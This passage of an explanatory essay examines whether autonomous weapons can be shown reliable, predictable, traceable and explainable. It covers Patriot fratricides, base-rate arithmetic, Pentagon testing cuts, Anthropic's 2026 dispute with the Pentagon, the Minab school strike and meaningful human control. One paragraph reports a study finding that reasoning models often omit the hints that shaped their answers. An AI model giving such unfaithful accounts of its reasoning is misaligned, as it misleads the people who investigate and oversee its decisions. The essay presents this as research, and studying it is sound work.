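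After 300 trials without a failure, testers can claim a failure rate below 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 such trials, which would take more than four years at 20 a day. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

Real test programmes for expensive weapons fall far short of this. According to POGO, an American watchdog group, the missile defence system THAAD intercepted 12 of 12 targets between 2007 and 2015, and its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, advertised a "100% success rate". The 3/n shortcut is slightly rough for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate, so the tests were compatible with a system that fails one time in five. POGO adds that such systems have struggled in battle, partly because their designers had not anticipated realistic threats.

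Safety-critical systems need far lower failure rates. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) puts the requirement at around one failure per 100 million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate through testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for a single machine, so engineers also prove properties of the design mathematically, build in fault tolerance and work out the operating limits. Sifakis argues that AI components cannot currently guarantee such rates on their own, because their behaviour comes from millions of learned parameters instead of explicit rules. The case for their reliability therefore depends more on test results, which are weak evidence about rare failures.

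Even after 30,000 trials without a failure, the bound on the failure rate holds only for the mix of conditions in those trials. If 300 of them took place in fog, the bound for fog is 1%, a hundred times weaker than the overall bound, and if none took place in snow, there is no bound for snow. The trials also have to be independent. A thousand passes over the same parked truck on the same afternoon provide little more evidence than one. Nor can a random sample of conditions represent an enemy who prepares adversarial inputs, because that enemy chooses conditions in which the weapon fails.

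Software updates weaken the result further. If engineers correct one line in a set of fixed rules, they can often show that the rest of the program behaves as before, so most of the old evidence still counts. Retraining a neural network can change nearly all of its internal numbers at once, so earlier trials may no longer show how it behaves, and an army that retrains its software every week will never accumulate 30,000 field trials of any one version. Engineers can rerun the old test images, which is quick and worth doing, but the network may pass those tests and still have a new mistake that none of them reveals.

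### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The best-documented failures of a highly automated weapon involved Patriot, an American land-based missile system, during the invasion of Iraq. Its task there was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US defence secretary, found, however, that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight successes and one probable success, and concluded that the battalions "operated reliably".

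Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly fighters, one American and one British, killing three aircrew. Fox News dates the incidents to March and April 2003. The system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radars. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

The Board pointed out that coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights past some 60 Patriot units, which meant millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, each a chance for a mistake. With that many chances, even a very improbable failure is likely to happen at least once.

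Patriot's record in the war looks better or worse depending on whether errors are counted per observation or per engagement. Over roughly two million observations, it wrongly shot down a friendly aircraft about once per million. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory instead gave a fratricide rate of 18% of engagements and called it unacceptable. That percentage is consistent with eleven engagements, two of friendly aircraft and nine of missiles. To prove before the war that the rate was below one in a million observations, testers would have needed three million observations without an error. Even a weapon that failed exactly once per million would be expected to shoot down two friendly aircraft in two million observations.

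Bad luck was only part of the explanation. The radio system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Missile batteries had little information from other radars. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but the crews faced nine missiles in a month, and more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

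Patriot was reliable at its main task but still killed friendly aircrew, because the conditions differed from the ones its designers had in mind. Exercises before the war had already produced some of the evidence for this, and a longer test programme would have achieved little if nobody acted on its results either.

### When real targets are rare

When real targets are rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. The ratio of 4,000 to 1 is an extreme case of this problem.

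In a town of 10,000 people, 100 of them combatants, a classifier that correctly identifies 95% of combatants and 95% of civilians would flag 95 combatants and 495 civilians (5% of 9,900). If weapon C, the drone that hunts people, used this classifier and attacked everyone it flagged, about 84% of the people it attacked would be civilians.

| Situation | Valid targets flagged | Others flagged by mistake | Valid share of those flagged |
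|---|---|---|---|
| 100 combatants among 10,000 people, 95% accuracy on both groups | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| The same town, but 99.9% accuracy on civilians | 95 | about 10 | about 91% |
| 9,000 valid targets among 10,000 objects, 95% accuracy on both groups | 8,550 | 50 | about 99% |

The second row shows that reducing mistakes about civilians matters most. Cutting the share of civilians mistaken for combatants from 5% to 0.1% raises the valid share from 16% to about 91%. Finding all 100 combatants instead of 95, with no improvement on civilians, would raise it only to 17%. The third row might describe an armoured force in an empty desert, where the classifier that performed badly in the town does very well. A buyer can therefore learn little about civilian risk from an advertised accuracy figure without also knowing where the weapon will operate.

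That share can change within hours. If 90 of the 100 combatants leave the town overnight, the original classifier will flag nine or ten combatants the next morning and still flag about 495 civilians, so the valid share drops to 2% even though the classifier's accuracy hasn't changed. A commander who doesn't know how many combatants remain can't foresee whether most of the people C attacks will be combatants or civilians, which makes C unpredictable even if its published error rates are correct.

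Repeated searching can also add mistakes. Suppose the better classifier, with 99.9% accuracy on civilians, scans the whole town ten times, and its errors on each pass are independent. It will flag practically all the combatants at least once, but also about 99 civilians, so the share of flagged people who are combatants falls from 91% to about half. If it misidentifies the same people every time, the extra passes add no mistakes. In practice, the errors are probably partly correlated, and tests on single images can't measure how much.

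Demonstrating 99.9% accuracy on civilians is also difficult. By the 3/n rule, testers must run the software on 3,000 independent civilians without it flagging any of them. A classifier with an error rate of exactly 0.1% would on average flag three and fail the test. To pass comfortably, the software must be considerably better than the standard, or the trial must be much larger.

### How armed forces test weapons

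Armed forces generally test autonomous weapons in stages. Engineers first run the software on recorded or simulated data, which lets them repeat a scene thousands of times and change one detail at a time. They then try the complete weapon on a range, and eventually ordinary troops use it in exercises that are supposed to resemble combat.

The European Defence Agency uses the term testability for how well testers can set criteria based on a system's operating conditions and then check whether the system meets them. It wants testers to be able to control the inputs, the model's configuration and the simulated surroundings, and to generate artificial data for situations that are hard to find or reproduce. This advice is good for finding faults but less helpful for estimating how often they will occur, because testers who make up rare situations no longer know how common those situations are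 in war.

The stages of testing with the most trials are also the least realistic. A simulator can run 30,000 attacks in an afternoon, but those runs bound the weapon's failure rate only in the simulator. An exercise with real troops, smoke and confusion may provide a few dozen. Testers can get more realistic trials by flying a weapon without its warhead and recording what it would have attacked, which is cheap enough to do often. This works best where someone can establish afterwards what each object was.

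In the United States, an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, is supposed to check whether new weapons work as intended before troops receive them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that the test office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to widen its oversight of a fast-track route for new weapons, but that by February 2026 its oversight list included just 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on that route. Scanlon (2026), who reports these findings in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, also links the staff cuts to weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability.

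Faults undermine predictability mainly when they are undocumented. A crew can keep its weapon out of heavy rain if it knows the weapon fails in those conditions. Otherwise, it learns about the fault in combat.

Outsiders also have less information about weapons testing now. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported in August that the Pentagon's testing office had removed all its public reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote in protest that transparency about the safety and effectiveness of major weapons was among the office's most important functions. The Pentagon defends the cuts to the office as a way to save money.

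The cuts make it harder for anyone to show that American autonomous weapons are reliable. A legislator or an ally who isn't allowed to know n, for example, can't use a failure bound of 3/n. But the cuts are not evidence that these weapons have become less reliable, because the figures cover weapons of every kind, and the armed services and manufacturers still run their own tests.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

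In 2026 Anthropic publicly argued that Claude, its family of general-purpose AI models, was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, always prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

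The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department by email that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake might be. He based this on the company's knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

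In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Amodei (2026) wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, is "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to improve reliability, but that the department had not accepted.

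The Pentagon answered mainly with an argument about authority, and in the replies quoted here its officials did not dispute the claim that the models are too unreliable. Hegseth had told Anthropic two days earlier that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company, called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" and accused him of wanting to control the military personally. A spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any plan to do what Anthropic feared. WFMD, a Maryland radio station, quotes him as saying that the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement".

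On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which shuts it out of defence contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws and has had opposite results. On 27 August the court in California ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The government had conceded in that case that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

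On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority, because weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed several similar rulings since 2018.

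Unpredictability came up in court, though neither case was about whether Claude can safely select targets. At the hearing in May, Katsas said the government was still concerned "that the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) notes that this opacity is not unique to Anthropic's models. If opacity is a good reason to keep a model out of military computer systems, it is a stronger reason not to let any similar model choose whom to kill. The government's lawyer put more emphasis on trust in the company and the prospect of new red lines.

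Amodei's claim deserves some weight. Anthropic knows its models' failures better than any customer does, and it risked losing a large customer by making the claim, although a reputation for caution also has commercial value. But neither the statement nor the emails the court quotes give an error rate for any weapons task. The claim also concerns general-purpose models as they were in February 2026, so newer models need their own evidence. It barely applies to weapons A and B, which can work with much simpler software.

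### How reliable is reliable enough

A standard of zero errors is unreasonable because no weapon or soldier meets it. It would also rule out a ship's defensive gun, without which the whole crew might die.

The law sets a more realistic benchmark but gives no number. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to verify targets and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Commanders are responsible for what they could reasonably have known at the time, so an honest and reasonable mistake is not a crime. A weapon that chooses correctly 16% of the time surely fails this test, because anyone who knows the figure has doubts about every person it flags. At 91% the answer is much less clear, and lawyers would ask whether more checking was feasible and what the attack was for. The deletion of "reliable" from the UN text in September did not change this, since the drafts had not included a number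 either.

Many people therefore compare the weapon with a human soldier. Amodei writes that fully autonomous weapons cannot be relied upon to exercise the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day. Supporters of autonomous weapons make a moral case for them on the grounds that they would outperform soldiers.

Both sides are short of data. There seems to be no published general rate at which soldiers mistake civilians for combatants. Investigators may count some of the wrongful shootings, but nobody records the thousands of times a soldier correctly held fire on a civilian, so there is no total from which to calculate a rate. The Patriot figures do include a total, but they can't serve as a human error rate because they measure crews and software together, and the crews had learned to trust the software.

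Experimenters could measure a human baseline by showing soldiers and software the same scenes, with the same information and time to decide, and counting false alarms and missed targets. They would have to choose which soldiers to test, since a rested specialist and a frightened conscript who hasn't slept for two nights will perform very differently. The fairest comparison may be with a soldier who uses the same software. The test would also leave out things soldiers do in the field, such as waiting, moving closer or shouting a question.

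A drone with the same error rate as a soldier could still harm many more people, because it may scan more people in an hour than a patrol meets in a week. Software errors are also correlated, so a thousand drones running the same program may all mistake the same kind of farm tool for a rifle on the same morning, whereas soldiers make different mistakes. A sensible benchmark would therefore include the total expected harm and the harm on the worst plausible day, along with the average error rate.

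### Weapons A, B and C

Weapon A, the ship's gun, can probably meet a demanding standard. Its rules are simple and rarely change, so old test results stay relevant. Testers can leave the gun unloaded while ordinary air traffic passes, log what it would have fired at, and collect tens of thousands of observations fairly quickly. Its crew can also learn what sets it off. When a person can't react in time, it is better to compare a ship that has the gun with one that doesn't than to compare the gun's error rate with a person's.

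The Patriot incidents are still relevant to A, because its reliability depends heavily on when the crew switch it on. In an attack over open sea, most fast objects heading for the ship are missiles, as in the third row of the table. Near a busy air route, nearly all the objects in the sky are friendly or civilian, so even a tiny error rate may be too high.

Weapon B could be reliable at recognising radars. On a laboratory bench, engineers can play thousands of recorded signals a day into its receiver and check each result against the known answer. Matching signals against a fixed library is also repeatable. The test results start to go out of date when someone adds entries to the library, but engineers can test the new entries in the same way.

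Predictability is harder to achieve with B, but its users can improve it by limiting the area and duration of the search and surveying the area just before launch. A commander can foresee the possible outcomes well enough when B is used over a stretch of desert with two known radar sites, but nobody can when it is used over a large inhabited region for several hours, however well it recognises radars.

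The first row of the table probably applies to weapon C, because fighters are usually a small minority of the people in a town. C would need an error rate on civilians of about 1 in 1,000 for even nine in ten of the people it attacked to be combatants. Its developers would have to demonstrate that rate again for each new version of the software and for each town that differs much from those in the tests.

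Testers would also have trouble scoring the tests. On a range, they know which vehicle is the tank. But if they fly C unarmed over a real town, nobody can say for certain which of the people it flagged were fighters, so nobody can count its mistakes. If they use actors, they know who is playing a fighter, but the actors behave as the testers imagine fighters and civilians behave. An army might therefore build a version of C that was accurate enough and still be unable to show this convincingly.

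## Traceability and explainability of an attack

Tests estimate how often a weapon will go wrong. If a weapon hits an ambulance instead of a radar, investigators have to work out what happened in that particular attack. A failure rate of 1% is little help, because they can't tell from it whether the cause was bad luck or someone loading the wrong file.

Traceability lets investigators reconstruct an attack from records, and explainability gives them an accurate and usable reason for the software's choice. The European Defence Agency uses "transparency" to mean telling the people concerned about a system's goals, known limits, data and training methods. Transparency differs from both traceability and explainability because this information does not record a particular attack.

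Diplomats also use "traceable" in different senses. At the Geneva talks that ended in September 2026, Britain's delegate defined the term, according to the UN's automatic transcript, as the ability to reconstruct the life cycle, data and decision logic behind an AI system's outputs. She said it generally does not refer to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision maker. Because her definition is so close to explainability, Britain suggested mentioning only explainability. The Chair's later summary of the final report mentions neither. Merging the two would have lost a useful distinction, because knowing which software a weapon carried, who launched it and where it flew can settle a case even when nobody can explain its choice of target.

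### The chain of records

Suppose weapon B, the radar-hunting munition, has struck an ambulance. The ambulance may have been parked beside a real radar that was transmitting. A faulty entry in B's signal library may have matched a harmless transmitter nearby, or the enemy may have set up a decoy. Jamming may have thrown off B's navigation, or B may have run out of fuel and come down. The crater would look much the same in all five cases, but each needs a different remedy, and seven kinds of record are needed to identify which one occurred.

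| Record | What it would settle | Where it is after the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Training data or signal library, and software version | Whether the software contained the error before launch | On the ground |
| Test record | Whether testers had seen this kind of error before | On the ground |
| Mission limits | Which area, hours and radar types the users had set | On the ground |
| Authorisation | Who approved the launch, and what they knew about the area | On the ground |
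| Sensor input | Which signals B received | Aboard B |
| Classification and confidence | Which library entry B matched, and how closely | Aboard B |
| Moment of release | When and where B committed itself to the dive | Aboard B |

When the warhead explodes, it destroys the records aboard B, which describe what the machine did. The remaining records, on the ground, mostly describe what people did. Investigators can use them to judge whether the launch was reasonable, but not to tell which of the five explanations is correct. They might spend months correcting a library entry that had nothing to do with the ambulance.

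In a similar real case, General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, said in August 2026 that an Indian loitering munition may have hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills by accident. *Kirana Hills Strike* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the munition had apparently run out of fuel while searching for radars near Sargodha during Operation Sindoor, India's campaign of May 2025. Chauhan may have had diplomatic reasons to be vague about a site that people associate with nuclear weapons. Still, more than a year after the campaign, his account does not establish whether the munition hit the hills.

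Records on the ground are easy to keep. The European Defence Agency recommends a checksum, a short number computed from a model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. Software can recompute it before each use, so that investigators know which version flew. For traceability, the agency also suggests measures such as risk assessments, documentation and periodic audits. These are useful, but of the measures it lists, only logging would record what happened in a particular attack.

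B could send its log home before it dives. A summary with the time, the position, the matched entry and the score might take 200 bytes, which a slow link of 1,000 bits a second can carry in under two seconds. But ten seconds of the raw signal could easily fill 800 megabytes, which would take 74 days to send over the same link. So investigators would probably get B's conclusion without the evidence they need to check whether the match was good.

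Even the summary may not arrive. An enemy who jams B may both cause the error and block the record of it, so the attacks that most need investigating are the most likely to leave no log. Some users will also want B not to transmit, because a transmission can reveal its position. An airliner's crash recorder survives because it is heavily armoured, but a small munition can't carry the several extra kilograms that would require.

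A log that survives may be secret, sometimes for good reason. An enemy who saw a library of radar signals would learn which signals B recognises and therefore which ones to change. Governments could let investigators with security clearance read the log. They could also publish a checksum of each log straight after an attack so that nobody could alter it unnoticed, but neither measure would let the victims' families see the evidence themselves.

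When drones attack as a group, one drone's recorder isn't enough to explain the attack. Suppose three drones share their readings, each reading gives a 60% chance that an object is a military radar, and the group attacks if the combined chance reaches 75%. If the software starts from even odds and treats the readings as independent, each reading multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Three readings give odds of about 3.4 to 1, or 77%, so the group attacks. Two readings would give only 69%, so if one drone's log is missing, the group will seem to have attacked when it should have held fire. If all three drones picked up the same reflection, the readings weren't independent and the 77% was wrong. Investigators can discover this only by comparing all three inputs.

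### What explanation methods can establish

B's matching is easy to explain if its log survives, by giving the signal's frequency and pulse rate and the entry closest to them. A neural network has no such list of entries, and usually no single internal number represents a recognizable concept such as "launch tube".

LIME is a common way to explain a neural network's answer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in 2016, and the European Defence Agency lists it as a method for interpretability. Suppose a network labels a picture of an ambulance "missile launcher". LIME makes many copies of the picture, hides random parts of each, and records how the network's score for that label changes. It then fits a weighted sum that estimates how much each part contributed to the score. The result is usually a heat map over the picture, and here it might highlight the rack on the ambulance's roof.

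That can be a valuable clue, but the estimate depends on how the analyst sets up the method. For example, a toy network might output 1 if it detects a roof rack or a striped shadow, and 0 if it detects neither. If the picture contains both, hiding either one alone leaves the output at 1, so a method that hides one part at a time gives both a weight of zero. LIME hides parts at random in many copies of the picture, and the rack affects the output only in copies where the shadow is hidden. If LIME counts every copy equally, the rack in this same picture gets a weight of 0.5 when each part is hidden half the time, but 0.1 when each part is hidden a tenth of the time.

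An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network did. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods by replacing a trained network's internal numbers with random ones, layer by layer. The network lost what it had learned, but some popular methods still produced nearly the same heat maps, largely because they were tracing the outlines of objects in the picture. The heat maps from other methods did change, as they should, so the result is a reason to check each method before using it rather than to reject them all.

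Language models can explain their decisions in words, but those explanations may leave out what influenced the decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Claude's unfaithful explanations were longer on average than its faithful ones. Newer models may do better, but an investigator who asks one why it ranked a building highly as a target needs separate evidence that the answer is true.

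The European Defence Agency's measure of explainability would not detect a well-written falsehood. It scores a piece of information by its relevance to a fixed set of questions, and false information can be fully relevant.

A plausible explanation is risky because it tends to end the inquiry. If the heat map highlights the roof rack, engineers may conclude that the network mistook the rack for launch tubes, add pictures of racks to the training data and declare the fault fixed. But the network may have relied mainly on the ground around the vehicle, like the radar network that Shaya found could identify most vehicles even when they were blanked out. If so, another ambulance parked on similar ground would be in the same danger, even without a rack.

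A better test is to change the suspected cause and run the network again. Engineers can edit the rack out of the picture, or add it to pictures of other ambulances. If the label doesn't change with the rack, the explanation is wrong. This test can reveal a lot about one decision, but not which training pictures caused the mistake. Engineers also need the original image and the exact version of the software to run it, so they generally can't explain an attack they can't trace.

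### The ship's gun and the drone that hunts people

Weapon A does well on both criteria. The gun stays on the ship after firing, with its radar data, settings and clock, so engineers can replay the data through its fixed rules to see why it fired. It is harder to reconstruct what the crew believed when they switched it on.

In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that later investigations blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. The ship's computers had recorded the airliner climbing, while some of the crew remembered it descending towards them. Without those recordings, investigators would have had to rely mainly on the crew's memories.

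Weapon C, the drone that selects people in a town, could be fairly traceable if it returned to base with its video or transmitted it throughout the flight. Explaining its choices is much harder. A heat map might highlight a man's hands and the object in them, and the software might report an 87% match with the description of a fighter. That would be a reason for the classification, but the legal question is whether the man was in fact a lawful target, and a resemblance to earlier pictures of fighters is weak evidence of that. If C carries its warhead into the target, as many small drones do, investigators may not even have the drone's images of him.

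### Whether a weapon has to be explainable

Supporters of the requirement base it on commanders' duties. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the UN experts, argues that adequately understanding a weapon's effects depends partly on traceability and explainability. Spain called these qualities cornerstones of compliance with humanitarian law. Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security made the most careful argument in a joint statement, though they focused on predictability. They said that no treaty on the law of war names predictability as a separate duty, but that nobody can take precautions or judge proportionality without foreseeing an attack's effects.

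Sceptics can point to heat-seeking missiles, which armies have used for decades even though they don't produce explanations for their changes of course. Forces accept them because they know from trials how they perform. The philosopher Alex John London made a similar case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. Some delegations in Geneva also argued that explainability and the other terms don't correspond to any existing legal duty.

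This comparison is partly sound, but it leaves out how much people know about a heat-seeking missile. Its engineers know that it steers towards heat, so they can predict that flares or the sun may mislead it. The pilot has usually chosen the target as well. With a neural network, there may be nobody who knows which features it relies on, so people have to judge it almost entirely by test results, which provide little information about rare failures.

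The two sides are also partly talking about different things, since a commander can often explain the effects of an attack without being able to explain how the software works. Australia proposed requiring weapons to be "adequately" predictable and explainable, enough to inform human judgement and keep the weapon's effects lawful. That seems about right, because the amount of explanation needed depends on the weapon and its use. Software that picks people out of a crowd needs a great deal more than a gun that fires at fast objects over open sea, which needs very little, and current methods may not be able to supply enough.

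Relying on tested performance makes records more important, since only records can show whether a weapon performs in war as it did in tests. Larry Lewis, a former American government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is about "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Utrecht University and its partner proposed a sentence for the UN report saying that states should keep records, such as operational logs, that are good enough to review how their weapons functioned. Even a government that thinks explainability is a fad would struggle to object to that on principle.

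### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Other counts differ, and there was still no complete list of the dead when AP (2026) reconstructed the attack in July.

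No public evidence shows that an autonomous weapon chose the school. The software at issue is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Minab is still a useful test of whether an attack can be reconstructed. In one way it is an easy test, because the relevant records were in databases and offices, where the attack could not destroy them.

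The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's parallel military. It was once inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show a wall between the two by 2016, Air Force Times reports. The school also had its own website.

Information about what went wrong inside the American military comes mainly from anonymous officials. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which reported that some analysts had noticed the changes but the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, in a note that never reached the people choosing targets because the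 systems weren't connected. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven then included the site in its recommendations for the first day, that some staff trusted those recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site.

In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who instead blamed people working from outdated information. Both accounts can be true, since software can recommend a site because of a human error in its database. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be correct in the narrow sense that Maven processed a false record as its designers intended.

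The role of Anthropic's Claude is less clear. Claude was running within Maven at the time, and The Decoder writes that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Neither report establishes what Claude did with this site.

Anthropic may not be able to find out. Its chief executive, Amodei, said in June that the company has no access to such information and doesn't know exactly how the military used its models. He still thought the principle that "a human makes the final decision" had been obeyed. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) rightly points out that these statements are hard to reconcile. Amodei may have been relying on how the procedure is supposed to work, which is not evidence about this strike. Anthropic is the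 company best placed to explain Claude's outputs, but it apparently can't see the inputs that produced them.

Even a full log might not show how a person decided to approve a strike. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, although many teams worked in parallel and some targets were chosen well in advance. Software can easily record that someone approved each target, but it can record what that person looked at or doubted only if the approval procedure includes asking them.

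The Pentagon's investigators seem to have reconstructed a good deal of what happened. In April they submitted findings to US Central Command, which ran the campaign, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. An official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed further study. President Trump said in early summer that he hadn't read the report and didn't think the United States was responsible. The Senate's armed services committee moved to limit Defense Secretary Hegseth's travel funds until he released the investigation, as Amnesty International USA notes. In October, IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) reported a plan to hold it back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor found that the Pentagon still had not published it.

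In 1988 the Pentagon released a censored version of its Vincennes report within about seven weeks of the shootdown. The Minab strike may be just as traceable for people with access to the files, but outsiders have had to reconstruct it from leaks.

If the press accounts are right, the decisive error was a database entry that was years out of date. A recorder on the missile would not have revealed it, because the log would have shown the missile flying to the coordinates it was given and hitting them.

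## Meaningful human control

People apparently approved the strike on the school in Minab, but with information so poor that their involvement protected nobody. Meaningful human control over the use of force is control that is more than a formality. Most participants in the debate want something like it, but the main accounts disagree about what it requires and lead to different conclusions about weapon B, the munition that hunts radars.

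### Origins of the phrase

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British government policy by the British campaign group Article 36. Ministers had told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the defence ministry described a drone that looks for a type of target and reports what it finds, and added that letting it fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be "entirely legal" if the software properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law.

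Both statements can be true if "control" is loose enough, because somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission. UK Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013) records a minister defending Britain's automatic defences on roughly this ground a few weeks later: a person is always involved in setting the parameters. Article 36 had already argued that setting parameters is clearly not enough. It wanted meaningful control over each individual attack, with at least three elements:

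- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects there.
- Action: a person starts the attack by a positive act.
- Accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

One attack may include several target objects. But the group thinks control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about the target, the context and the likely effects.

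The idea of meaningful human control spread quickly. Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, told the Human Rights Council that people should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. The idea was a major theme of the first UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014, as Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) recounts.

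The vagueness of "meaningful human control" helped it win support. Article 36's *Evaluating human control* (2013) calls the phrase a "placeholder". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) point out that it let people avoid the stubborn problem of where automation ends and autonomy begins. Governments that wanted a ban could read the phrase as a ban, while those that owned automatic ship's guns could read it as a description of what their crews already did. Diplomats would also find it awkward to oppose human control described as "meaningful".

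Agreement on the phrase "meaningful human control" settles very little. Horowitz and Scharre, then at the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that it could become an "empty platitude". In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper for the US Air Force's university, Cook calls the standard useless and potentially harmful unless it is refined, and recommends a refined version.

### Informed decisions by trained operators

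Horowitz and Scharre started from the ways armed forces already use weapons. They reasoned that states would not adopt a definition that condemned weapons nobody objects to, and that such a definition would also miss whatever is new about autonomy. They arrived at three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
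- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

Their example of a failure is a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. A pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers, but combines their output with other knowledge to judge whether the shot is lawful. At least 30 countries had automatic defences like weapon A, the ship's gun. Their crews exercise control by setting the rules for engagement, deciding when to switch the system on, and watching it so that they can switch it off.

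Horowitz and Scharre also reject a stricter test from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics. That test requires a commander to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of quickly calling off the attack. They reply that nobody could call back a thrown rock, and that commanders have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the catapult.

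The comparison with a rock is a good answer to the demand for full awareness but a weaker one to the demand for a way to stop an attack. A rock lands within seconds, so the situation hardly has time to change, whereas it has plenty of time to change while a munition circles for two hours.

Horowitz and Scharre's second component is also unclear for a weapon that picks its own target, because at launch there is no particular target for the operator to know about. If knowing the type of target is enough, B passes easily. If the operator must know the particular object, no autonomous weapon can pass, not even the ship's guns that the account was meant to include. Horowitz and Scharre presumably intend something in between, but they do not say how much knowledge of the surroundings makes up for not knowing the target.

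### Tracking and tracing

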